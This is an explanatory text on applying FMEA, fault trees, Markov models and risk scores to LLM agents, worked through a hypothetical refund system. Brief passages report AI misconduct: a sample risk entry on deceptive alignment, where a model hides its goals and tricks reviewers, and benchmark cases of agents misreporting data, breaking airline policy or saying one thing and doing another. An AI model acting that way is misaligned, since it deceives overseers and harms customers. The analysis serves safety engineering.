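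Even one tool can do harm of very different sizes. Pan and colleagues write the risk of an agent breaking its rules as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

where the second factor is the average severity of the violations that occur. They warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and an average describes such a mixture badly. If 99 wrong refunds cost 20 dollars each and one costs 2,000, the average is about 40 dollars, which is twice the usual loss and nowhere near the worst one. The team would do better to give small and large refunds separate rows.

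### Occurrence and the kind of request

To score occurrence consistently, the team needs a scale that ties scores to frequencies. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses one from radiation oncology. A 1 means that fewer than 0.01 percent of cases fail, and a 10 means that more than 5 percent do. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, advises manufacturers to base occurrence partly on validation data, so that a model with 94 percent accuracy has a failure rate of about 6 percent. That rate is a 10 on the radiation oncology scale. Many useful models would also get a 10, so the score would not distinguish between them.

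The 6 percent is also an average over the test cases. A model that fails on 1 percent of easy messages and 51 percent of hard ones has a failure rate of 6 percent if one message in ten is hard. Engineers call the mix of inputs in real use the *operational profile*. If the shop starts getting more hard messages, the failure rate rises even though the model hasn't changed.

Suppose the shop sells laptops, and the team gives a wrongly refunded laptop a severity of 7. Here are illustrative scores for the same failure mode on two kinds of request.

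| Kind of request | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer cancels and asks for the money back | 7 | 2 | 5 | 70 |
| The customer says the laptop arrived broken | 7 | 9 | 5 | 315 |

The model rarely misjudges a cancellation, because the order record shows whether the laptop has left the warehouse. For a broken laptop, it has only the customer's word. A team that wrote one row for both might score occurrence at 3, since cancellations are much more common, and get 7 × 3 × 5 = 105. The missing parcel row in the first worksheet scored 120, so the team would put off the broken laptops, which should have come first. Each row therefore has to state the kind of request it covers. It should also name the model version, since a new version may handle the same requests differently.

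The team also has to agree whether to score the error rate within each type of request or the number of errors across all requests. Suppose the model wrongly approves 4 percent of broken-laptop claims and 0.02 percent of cancellations, which makes the error rate 200 times as high for claims. If 2 percent of all requests are claims and 40 percent are cancellations, then 100,000 requests produce 80 wrong approvals from claims and 8 from cancellations, only ten times as many. An engineer looking for the model's weak spots needs the error rates, while a manager looking for the shop's losses needs the totals. The team can score either one, but it can't rank rows that use different measures. Pan and colleagues raise a similar problem with published AI incident reports, which rarely include the number of tasks the system handled, so they use the reports to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

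### Detection when the checker is also a model

The refund system has two checks before payment, the fixed rule and the second model. The rule is easy to score. It should get a 1 for refunds above the order's value, which it always catches, and a 10 for false claims for the right amount, which it never catches. The second model is as hard to score as the first, because its performance also depends on the message and the version. The 5 in the table is probably too low for the broken laptops, since the second model reads the same customer's story and has no more evidence than the first. A detection score of 8 would raise that row from 315 to 504.

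On the radiation oncology scale, a 10 for detection means the checks miss more than 20 percent of failures. A second model that misses a quarter of the wrong proposals would therefore get a 10, the same as no second model, even though it would prevent three quarters of the wrong payments.

A check also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. An auditor who reviews last month's refunds may find nearly all the wrong ones, but the money has already gone. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of violations that a system blocks before they have any outside effect. For the refund row, this means counting only checks that act before payment.

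Mercolli and colleagues, who work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital, filled in a worksheet for a hospital process in which a machine learning model analyses a scan and a physician then decides on treatment. They gave a faulty prediction three possible causes:

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
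| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A model is non-robust if small changes to its input can greatly change its output. For example, Mercolli and colleagues altered a CT scan so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a model's outline of the liver became clearly worse.

The score of 240 is the highest in their worksheet, but it comes from caution, not measurement. They assume no knowledge of the model's robustness, and their first pass deliberately ignores existing checks. They then point out that a physician reviews every output, which would justify a lower detection score. If they used the detection score of 2 that they give faulty model output at the physician's stage, the product would be 48. They also give faulty output an occurrence score of 6 at that stage, although none of the three causes above scores more than 3. They say the scores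 are generic and that nobody should use them as a reference for a real analysis.

Mercolli and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis can accommodate a model regardless of how robust it is. That is true in the sense that a team can always enter a cautious score. But a team can do that without testing the model, so a completed worksheet is not evidence that anyone has tested the model's robustness.

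### What multiplying the scores hides

Two more rows for the refund system get the same score. In one, the first model's reply contains another customer's card details, which the team scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. In the other, the model sends a malformed proposal and the harness has to prompt it again, so the customer waits a few more seconds. The team scores this 3 × 10 × 2 = 60. A team working down the list would treat the leak and the delay as equally urgent. In all, 24 combinations of scores produce a 60. An easy remedy is to sort the rows by severity and use the product only to order rows of similar severity.

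Mercolli and colleagues themselves doubt whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful. The scores are positions on a scale, and equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in risk. If every step on their occurrence scale multiplies the frequency by the same factor, that factor is roughly two. The shop's rates of 0.02 percent for cancellations and 4 percent for broken laptops then correspond to the occurrence scores of 2 and 9 in the table. The mistake is 200 times as likely in the second row, but the risk priority number is only 4.5 times as high.

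Small disagreements also compound when the scores are multiplied. If one team member scores the broken-laptop row a point lower in every column, the result is 6 × 8 × 4 = 192, and if another scores it a point higher, the result is 8 × 10 × 6 = 480. Both would call the difference minor, yet it could easily move the row from the middle of the list to the top.

### Scores with no recorded failures behind them

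Some teams want to score failures that nobody has counted. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample FMEA entry for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The part being analyzed is the training method meant to make the model behave well, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer training. The cause is training that rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers, and the effect is harmful actions by the system that nobody asked for. The entry rates severity as "catastrophic", occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as "extremely low".

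The severity rating follows from their description of the effect, and the detection rating from their reasoning that a deception is by definition not obvious. But something that isn't obvious may still be detectable, and elsewhere in the same table they list red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and tools for interpreting a model's internal workings as barriers against losing control of an AI. The occurrence rating isn't based on an observed frequency, which would be hard to get because failures that the checks miss aren't counted. The shop has a milder form of this problem. If it discovers only one wrong refund in five, ten known cases mean about fifty in total.

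Touzet and colleagues say that the resulting "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment in further risk estimates and mitigation. But multiplying the ratings doesn't produce an extreme score. With 10 for severity, 10 for detection and 1, 2 or 3 for occurrence, the risk priority number is 100, 200 or 300, below the 315 for broken laptops. The case for investing may well be good, but it rests almost entirely on the severity, and the multiplication adds nothing to it. The entry is only an illustration in an overview of methods, and Touzet and colleagues warn elsewhere against giving numbers too much weight because they look precise. Where data are lacking, they recommend using a formal procedure to consult a varied group of experts, and training those experts to calibrate their estimates.

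Pan and colleagues leave out the scores. Their *AI-FMEA* is a table of 12 failure modes with the typical causes of each, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. It also assigns each failure mode to one or more of four levels: the technical component, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions, the signals include an attempted destructive tool call, and the controls include an independent gate that must approve the action.

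For the shop, the signals are probably more useful than a detection score. One signal of unsupported output is that it contradicts its source. The shop could require every missing-parcel proposal to cite a delivery record, and the harness could check that the record exists and shows no delivery. Ordinary code would then catch some of the refunds that the fixed rule permits but the shop doesn't owe. The table doesn't rank the 12 failure modes, so the shop must decide which to address first.

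### Analysing the work around the model

Another way to avoid scoring a model's open-ended behaviour is to apply FMEA to the process that produces or uses the model, because a process has a limited number of steps. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried this with text-to-image systems. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who use them. They then applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to three parts of the work. The table gives the number of failure modes from FMEA and of unsafe control actions from STPA.

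| Part of the work | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the finished product | 11 | 9 |

Some of these failures would be hard to find by testing the model alone. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words used by particular social groups. The image model would then never learn those words, and artists from those groups would find the tool less useful. STPA also identified problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late.

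The trial showed that people can use both methods to find plausible failures without knowing much about the model, but it didn't test the scores. Rismani and colleagues used the car industry's scales for severity, occurrence and detection, but had no record of real failures to compare the results with. They acknowledge that the findings depend heavily on how the analyst maps the system. The lead author did most of the work, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and none of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also left out the architecture of the image model because they found it hard to divide into components. In a later study, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), the lead author kept to STPA.

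*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), adapts process FMEA to the whole of machine learning development. Most of the team work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Carmakers use process FMEA to find out how a production line could turn out bad parts. The paper replaces the production line with 11 steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing how the deployed model performs. Its template already lists failure modes, causes and known remedies for each step. For example, if data arrive late, a team may train its model on information from the wrong season, and the remedy is to specify in the request when and where to collect the data. The columns for severity, occurrence, detection and the risk priority number are the same as in an ordinary process FMEA.

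The template makes it harder to forget a step, and the entries are specific enough to act on. But failures in development cause the model's later failures, and the template doesn't quantify that link. A team can know that its training data cover too little winter driving without knowing how often the truck will misjudge a snowy road. The occurrence score is also hard to apply to a step that a team carries out only a few times a year, because it isn't clear what it would mean for 0.01 percent of data requests to be incomplete.

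The 2025 paper left a demonstration of the method to future work. Its follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It also introduces special criteria for all three scores, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning development. The revised method adds two steps. In one, the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before collecting any data. The other covers how the team constructs the correct answers or rewards for training.

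The refund shop probably buys its models from a provider, so it can't inspect most of these steps. It can still analyse its own process, which includes writing the prompt, choosing test messages and switching to a new model version. According to the template, an unrepresentative test set gives a false sense of reliability. This would happen if the shop tested a new version just before Christmas using messages from a quiet month.

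### Scoring failures while the system runs

A team usually fills in an FMEA before failures happen. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) instead score problems as they appear in the records of a running system. Automated monitors look for anything unusual, and fixed rules determine whether a person should investigate each finding, based on its severity. The four severity levels come from a US military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible.

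Boston and colleagues tested the method on a financial audit agent whose task was to look for signs that a company had failed to record bills it owed at the end of the year. They generated 120 bundles of ten documents for fictional manufacturers, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the bundles, they also made a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total or dates in an impossible order. The errors were of five types and ranged from easy to very hard to spot. The agent processed both versions of those 100 bundles and the clean version of the other 20, for a total of 220 runs.

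The researchers knew of two defects in the agent. It read every document as an invoice, and the stage meant to compare documents received nothing to compare them with. The agent never reported an error in any document.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The rules sent the 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking and the 243 critical ones to a person.

| What the monitors found | Findings | Severity |
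|---|---|---|
| Extracted data not supported by the document | 10,057 | Marginal |
| Other irregularities, about half of them in timing | 153 | Marginal |
| Fewer documents processed than expected | 220 | Critical |
| Less complete extraction than in other runs | 23 | Critical |

Runs with planted errors were indistinguishable from clean ones, although Boston and colleagues had expected the variation in the findings to separate them. They think the agent's defects hid the errors. An agent that reads a shipping document as an invoice sets off the same alarms whether or not the document contains a wrong quantity. They expect complete masking only from defects that affect every document in the same way. A defect that cut off long documents, for example, would leave errors in short ones detectable.

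The main practical result is a 43-fold reduction in the findings people had to look at, from 10,453 to 243. However, 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden files created by macOS and so expected 20 documents where there were 10. Boston and colleagues disclose this and calculate that the reduction without those findings is 445-fold. A larger reduction is an improvement only if the findings nobody looks at are unimportant, which is doubtful here. The 10,057 findings in the first row came from the agent treating every document as an invoice, one of the two defects that made it useless. The rules rated each of these findings marginal and sent none to a person. An engineer who saw about 46 of them in every run would surely investigate, but only because of their number, which the rules didn't use.

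The experiment shows that simple monitors can reveal faults in how the parts of an agent fit together, and that fixed rules can sort thousands of findings without a person classifying each one. It doesn't show that the severity levels match real harm, since the researchers assigned them to the monitors in advance. The full method also considers probability and exposure (how widely a failure's effects spread), but the experiment used only severity, so it didn't test anything like an occurrence score. It also couldn't show whether the rules would alert a person to a wrong audit result, because the monitors detected none of the 100 planted errors.

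Boston and colleagues predict that the monitors will start to detect errors in the agent's work once developers fix the defects, but they haven't tested this. The refund shop could run a similar experiment by planting false claims among its test messages and counting how many reach an employee before the payment goes out.

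## Drawing a fault tree around a model

The fault tree for the refund system so far stops at the two models. "First model misjudges the request" is a basic event with an invented probability of 0.004. An analyst studying a valve would usually go one level further, to a worn seal or a jammed spring, because engineers have data on seals and springs. Whether the shop should do the same for a model depends on whether its errors come from separate parts.

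### Where to stop

The shop can leave the model's misjudgment as an *undeveloped event*, one that isn't broken down further, which fault trees mark with a diamond. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that analysts do this when they lack the information to break an event down or don't think it important enough. The misjudgment is clearly important, so the reason here is lack of information. The shop can still estimate the event's probability if it checks enough proposals.

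The shop can instead put an OR gate under the event and list three causes: the harness looks up the wrong record, the model misreads the policy, or the customer's message misleads the model.

Ordinary code looks up the record, so engineers can rerun the lookup on old orders without the model, count how often it returns the wrong record, and fix it without changing anything else. A wrong record therefore makes sense as a separate event in the fault tree. The separation isn't perfect, because the model might detect that the record belongs to someone else's order. A cautious analyst assumes that it never does, or tests it with wrong records.

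The other two causes lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. No part of the model handles only the policy, so the shop has no such part to test or replace. Adding a sentence about return periods to the prompt may also change how readily the model accepts customers' claims. The shop can still label past errors as "misread policy" or "misled", but the labels don't correspond to two components with their own failure rates.

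The mix of errors can also change completely with a new model. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They read 131 airline conversations that the benchmark had counted as successes but in which an automated judge had found a violation. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of each model's total.

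| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates the policy | 29.7 | 47.8 | 26.3 |
| Does something the policy forbids | 35.1 | 30.4 | 24.2 |
| Misreports data | 5.4 | 17.4 | 28.4 |
| Says one thing and does another | 18.9 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
| Ignores the customer's wishes or questions | 10.8 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

These figures are shares of errors, not error rates, and they exclude the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. Even so, a shop that had divided 0.004 among such causes for one of these models would have to redo the division after switching to another.

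One error can also lead to another. In one conversation, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that the original ticket had cost 131 dollars, when it had cost 161. It then quoted 69 dollars for an upgrade, and after the customer agreed, it charged 209. An OR gate would show the false price and the unauthorized charge as alternatives, although the first led to the second. The shop should therefore show the causes in the harness separately and leave the rest of the model's errors as one undeveloped event.

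### What the tree gives without model probabilities

Here is the refund tree with the lookup separated. A and B now cover only the errors the models make when the prompt contains the right record.

```
The system pays a refund the shop does not owe            [OR]
 |
 |-- Both models accept a wrong refund                    [AND]
 |     |-- First model proposes it                        [OR]
 |     |     |-- R: lookup returns the wrong record
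 |     |     |-- A: model errs with the right record      <undeveloped>
 |     |
 |     |-- Second model approves it                       [OR]
 |           |-- R: lookup returns the wrong record
 |           |-- B: model errs with the right record      <undeveloped>
 |
 |-- C: payment tool fault
```

R appears twice because the harness gives both models the same record. The minimal cut sets are {R}, {A, B} and {C}, so the lookup is a single point of failure. The earlier tree did not show this because it included the wrong record in both models' errors. Ruijters and Stoelinga give a similar example, a computer with two processors that share a power supply. The second processor protects against a fault in the first, but not against a power failure.

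The shop can also use the tree to evaluate a check outside the models. For example, the harness could ask the parcel carrier directly whether it delivered the order, and block the refund if it did. If D is a failure of this check, then for missing-parcel claims {R} becomes {R, D} and {A, B} becomes {A, B, D}, so no single error before the payment tool can cause a wrong refund. The shop can conclude this without knowing how often either model errs. The check doesn't help with lamps that customers falsely report as broken, and it doesn't affect {C}, because the payment tool acts after the check. A third model would also add an event to the cut sets, but it might make the same mistakes as the first two.

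The tree can also turn the missing probability into a requirement. Suppose the shop will accept one wrong refund in 100,000 requests, or 0.00001. It has fixed the lookup, the second model wrongly approves 0.004 of requests independently of the first, and the payment tool's fault rate is 0.000001. If p is the first model's error rate, then

p × 0.004 + 0.000001 < 0.00001

p < 0.000009 / 0.004 = 0.00225

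The first model may therefore make at most 225 wrong proposals in 100,000 requests. At the invented rate of 0.004 it makes 400, so the shop has to cut the first model's errors by about 44 percent or improve the second model by as much. A perfect payment tool would raise the limit only to 250 in 100,000.

If the shop hasn't fixed the lookup, R needs a share of the budget too. Even with perfect models, R would have to stay below 0.000009, because nothing downstream catches a lookup error. The lookup therefore has to be 250 times as reliable as the first model. An engineer who assumed the language model was the weak part could easily spend money improving the wrong part.

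The limit of 0.00225 depends heavily on the two models being independent. If the second model approved half of the first one's mistakes, p would have to stay below 0.000018. The budget only sets a target for the model, so the shop still needs evidence that the model meets it.

### When the agent chooses its own steps

Suppose the shop replaces the fixed harness with an agent that decides whether to look up the delivery, search the policy, question the customer or call the payment tool. The tree then depends on the agent's decisions, which can differ between identical requests.

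Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the variation came from the models. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found 2.3 to 4.2 sequences in ten runs of agents that had only three tools. Both studies used random sampling, but *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that runs can diverge without it, for instance when a tool returns something different.

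Variation in the sequence of calls is associated with failure. In Yagubyan's data, 90 percent of runs were correct in the half of cases with the more consistent sequences, compared with 61 percent in the other half. Mehta found a similar gap, though much of it came from the difficulty of the questions. In Yagubyan's study, variation in the details of the calls, such as search terms, did not predict failure. That may not hold for a shop's refund system, because the details of its calls include the amount and the order number.

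Two or three sequences per task may sound manageable, since the shop could draw a tree for each. But Yagubyan's tasks took only about two or three tool calls, and the counts are for repeats of one request. Different customers would produce many more sequences. Rare ones can also matter most. Suppose the agent checks the delivery first in 90 percent of runs and then wrongly proposes a refund in 0.1 percent of them. In the other 10 percent it skips the check and errs in 2 percent. The total is

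0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

and the runs without the check account for more than two thirds of it. An analyst who drew only the usual sequence would miss most of the risk.

The shop can avoid some of this by having the harness refuse any payment call unless the agent has already looked up the delivery. The top of the tree stays the same however the agent reaches its decision, because the money can only leave through the payment tool. A check there covers every sequence, and everything the agent does before that call can be one undeveloped event.

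### Long runs and repairs

An agent that works for longer has more chances to go wrong. If each of 50 steps has a 1 percent chance of an error and any error ruins the run, the run fails with probability

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

This is an OR gate with 50 inputs. The figure is right only if the errors are independent and the agent never repairs one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula only as a baseline, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes it as a useful null model that experiments haven't confirmed.

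Errors seem to cluster. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also infers that step errors are positively correlated, and concludes that this makes long runs far worse than the formula predicts. That conclusion doesn't follow if the average error rate per step stays the same. In the extreme case, 1 percent of runs would contain 50 errors each and the rest none, so only 1 percent of runs would fail instead of 39 percent.

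Long runs get worse if the error rate rises along the way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But Toby Ord argued in a February 2026 post that an agent's risk of failing declines as a task goes on. Data pooled from many tasks can show a decline simply because agents fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) concludes that repeated runs are needed to tell how the risk changes within a task.

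To include repairs, Wang and colleagues use a *Markov chain*, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them at each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state. Their chain has three states. For the refund agent, "clean" could mean that it has its facts right, "contaminated" that it wrongly believes the parcel is lost, and "failed" that it has sent the money.

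| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 0.95 − r | 0.05 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here r is the chance that the agent notices and corrects its mistake at a given step. If r is 0.25, then after two steps the agent is clean with probability 0.9484, contaminated with probability 0.0501 and failed with probability 0.0015. The chance that it hasn't failed after 100 steps is about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 if it never corrects its mistakes. The numbers are invented, but they show that correcting mistakes can make an agent much less likely to fail, even if it makes them just as often.

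Researchers disagree about how often that happens. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 written solutions to problems in mathematics, science and debate. In the solutions by reasoning models, most wrong steps played no part in the final answer. Agents that act over long periods seem to do worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that they rarely detect their first mistake and seldom recover from it.

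Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. That last result is weak evidence about r, because a run in which an agent fully repaired its mistake would probably not have failed and so would not be in the sample. The ignored evidence is more useful because it suggests that a separate check could raise r by reading what the agent has already seen.

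### Errors that cancel

Standard fault trees are *coherent*, which means that "a failed system remains failed if more failures occur" (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026, *Actual causality in fault trees*). This does not always hold for agents.

In one of the conversations that Cao and colleagues read, a customer with a family emergency asked Mistral-Large-3 to cancel a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The model offered to cancel it anyway and add a $100 travel certificate, and the customer accepted. The conversation ended before the model called the cancellation tool, so the ticket stayed valid and the benchmark scored the run as a success.

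Suppose the top event is that the airline cancels a ticket against its policy. The model's decision to cancel is enough to cause it, so that decision is a cut set. But if the model also fails to call the tool, the ticket isn't cancelled, so adding a failure to the cut set prevents the top event. The simulated customer ended this conversation, so the missing call wasn't clearly the model's fault. However, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 also repeatedly agreed to an action and then never carried it out.

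Suppose an airline's agent selects a forbidden cancellation in 1 percent of runs but fails to carry it out in a fifth of those. Forbidden cancellations then occur in 0.8 percent of runs. If engineers fix the second fault, the figure rises to 1 percent. This can't happen in a coherent fault tree, where making one part more reliable never makes the top event more likely.

Analysts can represent such cases with a NOT gate, though Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that a tree that needs one often contains a modelling error. It is simpler to leave the helpful failure out and accept an estimate that is slightly too high. The team should also check whether it has the right top event. The customer left believing that the airline had agreed to cancel the ticket and issue the certificate, so if the top event is "the customer leaves with false information", the missing call made things worse.

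### Dynamic fault trees and Markov models

The order of events matters when an agent retries a refund. If the payment tool doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the money was sent. Retrying is correct if the first attempt failed, but the customer gets two refunds if it went through and only the confirmation was lost. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53 percent of trials.

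An ordinary AND gate would combine "the payment goes through" and "the agent sends another request" without regard to order. *Dynamic fault trees* add gates for such cases:

- A *priority AND* gate requires its inputs to occur in a given order, so the double refund happens only if the retry follows a successful payment.
- A *functional dependency* gate makes one event trigger others. An outage at the model provider, for instance, stops both models.
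- A *spare* gate represents a backup that takes over when the main part fails, such as a second provider.

The shop can reduce double refunds by attaching an identifier to each request, so that the payment service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. In another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, doing this for every request cut duplicates from 28 percent to 4 percent. They warn that a language model may word its retry differently, so an identifier computed from the request's text might not match. The shop should build the identifier from the order and item numbers instead.

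To calculate probabilities, software usually converts the dynamic tree into a Markov chain whose states record which events have happened and, where it matters, in what order. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a toolchain that passes the tree to Storm, a program that solves such chains. The number of states grows quickly as events are added. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with three basic events and 16 states. Ten events would need 9,864,101 states if the chain recorded every order, although software can often merge or avoid many of them.

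Dynamic trees can represent the order of failures that the analyst has listed, but not an agent that returns to an earlier step, because a fault tree contains no loops. A team can instead build a Markov chain from records of an agent's runs, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does. The method groups similar steps into states and counts how often runs move from each state to another, to success or to failure. Statistical tests then check whether the chain fits, including whether the previous step helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. In tests on seven controlled systems, the predicted chance of success by a given step was always within 0.053 of the success rate in runs not used to build the chain. The method hasn't yet been tried on raw runs from τ-bench.

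An error of 0.053 may be acceptable for comparing agents, but the shop's target is 0.00001. The method also adds one imaginary observation to every count so that unseen moves don't get a probability of zero. In a chain with five intermediate states, a state the agent has visited 100 times without failing gets a failure probability of 1/107, or about 0.9 percent. That is more than 900 times the shop's target, and it comes entirely from the imaginary observation.

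The agent's memory is another problem. If the agent misreads the policy at step 3, the mistake is still in its context at step 20, but a state called "checking the record" doesn't record that. A test that looks back only one extra step might miss the connection between the two steps.

### FRIESA-K

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) combines a Markov chain with a description of how a failure spreads. It divides a system into seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and time. In each layer, information or actions can be corrupted, delayed, omitted, replayed or misused through that layer's links with others. A *failure path* is a sequence of such faults. In the shop, one could run from a corrupted delivery record to a wrong proposal to a wrong payment.

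Their formula, FRIESA-K, gives each path a risk score:

risk = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ how easily it can reach the system, E how easily it can exploit it, S the severity of the final outcome and A how much the damage spreads along the way. K measures the effectiveness of the controls:

K = P(catastrophe without the controls) / P(catastrophe with them)

Both probabilities cover a fixed period and come from a Markov chain with states such as "compromised", "detected", "contained" and "catastrophic". In the original refund tree, removing the second model raises the probability of a wrong refund from 0.000017 to 0.004001, so the second model's K would be about 235. If the second model approved every mistake the first model made, its K would be 1.

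Karim and colleagues apply the formula to a warehouse robot that has to stop before a collision and to a banking agent that processes loan documents. They trace a path from a corrupted sensor reading to unsafe movement for the robot, and from a corrupted record to misuse of the loan process for the banking agent.

| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
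| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Severity × amplification (S × A) | 2,970,000 | 1,125,000 |
| Risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |

The controls in these examples are weak. Multiplying K by the probability in the row above shows that they reduce the robot's chance of catastrophe from about 77 percent to 51 percent, and the bank's from about 30 percent to 22 percent.

Karim and colleagues say that the scores use default values, are not calibrated to money or physical damage, and are only for comparison. The comparison itself depends mostly on the values they chose. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank's, and the product of its severity and amplification is 2.64 times the bank's. The other factors, including K, almost cancel out, so the Markov chain has little influence on the result. Both cases cover only 0.75 seconds, which suits an imminent robot collision better than a loan application. Karim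 and colleagues describe the banking case as a short slice of a longer process.

K is probably the most useful part for the shop, because a team has to estimate how much a control changes the outcome to calculate it. But K is a ratio, so a control that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 40 percent has the same K as one that cuts it from 0.8 percent to 0.4 percent. The formula also scores only one path at a time, and an analyst still has to find the paths by hand. Karim and colleagues do not cover systems in which several agents share controls, which they leave to future work.

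## Whether a model has a failure probability

The refund tree gives the first model a 0.004 chance of misjudging a request. Engineers get such figures for relays and pumps by counting past failures. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees don't suit AI because both methods rely on a kind of failure that software doesn't have. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023 and reissued it as a preprint in June 2026.

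### Khlaaf's objection

Hardware techniques deal with *random* failures. Radiation may damage one chip and leave an identical one next to it intact, but over thousands of chips the failures occur at a fairly steady rate. Engineers know what each part should do, how long it usually runs before it fails and how long a repair takes.

Software failures are *systematic*. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, defines a systematic failure as one with a particular cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or a similar factor can remove. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, a design mistake that lets two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Every copy of the program contains the mistake, so installing a fresh copy doesn't help. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software as if it failed at random is infeasible and does little to uncover the design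 mistakes behind the failures.

Khlaaf thinks AI makes matters worse, because models are large and complex, their outputs vary, and they can fail in new ways. The varying output is a weak reason, since die rolls also vary and their probabilities are known. The shop can count wrong refunds without having foreseen their causes, so new kinds of failure are less of an obstacle than they seem, though a more serious one than varying output. The point about design mistakes is stronger, because the shop can't learn from a figure of 0.004 that the prompt lacks the delivery record.

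Khlaaf's own method also needs probabilities, because it adapts a US military standard that ranks each hazard by its severity and probability. In one illustration, a language model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others, and Khlaaf rates the probability as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf doesn't specify how to arrive at such a figure and calls the failure probabilities of AI systems an open problem. The objection is therefore mainly to deriving probabilities the way hardware engineers do.

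Makers of safety-critical software follow stricter development methods when a failure would be more dangerous, and assessors accept this instead of a measured failure rate. But as Khlaaf points out, a model's design determines how it learns and not what it learns, so careful design is much weaker evidence about its behaviour. If the shop can't rely on the development process, it has to rely on a measured failure rate, so it matters a great deal whether that rate means anything.

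### The dispute about software

Engineers were arguing about whether software has a failure probability long before language models. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, say that when mechanical engineers ask for a program's reliability, the honest answer is either 1 or 0. Tudor had argued more fully on a mailing list, in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), that a program has no reliability because it isn't random, even though its environment may well be.

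*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) argues that "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, not when failures happen. If a program fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone fixes it. But nobody knows when a customer will next send that input, so the failures still happen at random times.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) defines the *probability of failure on demand* as the chance that a program gives an incorrect output on an input drawn from its operational profile. The profile gives each possible input's chance of arriving, and the program's output for each input is either correct or incorrect. If the probability of failure is 0.004, the first failure comes after 250 demands on average.

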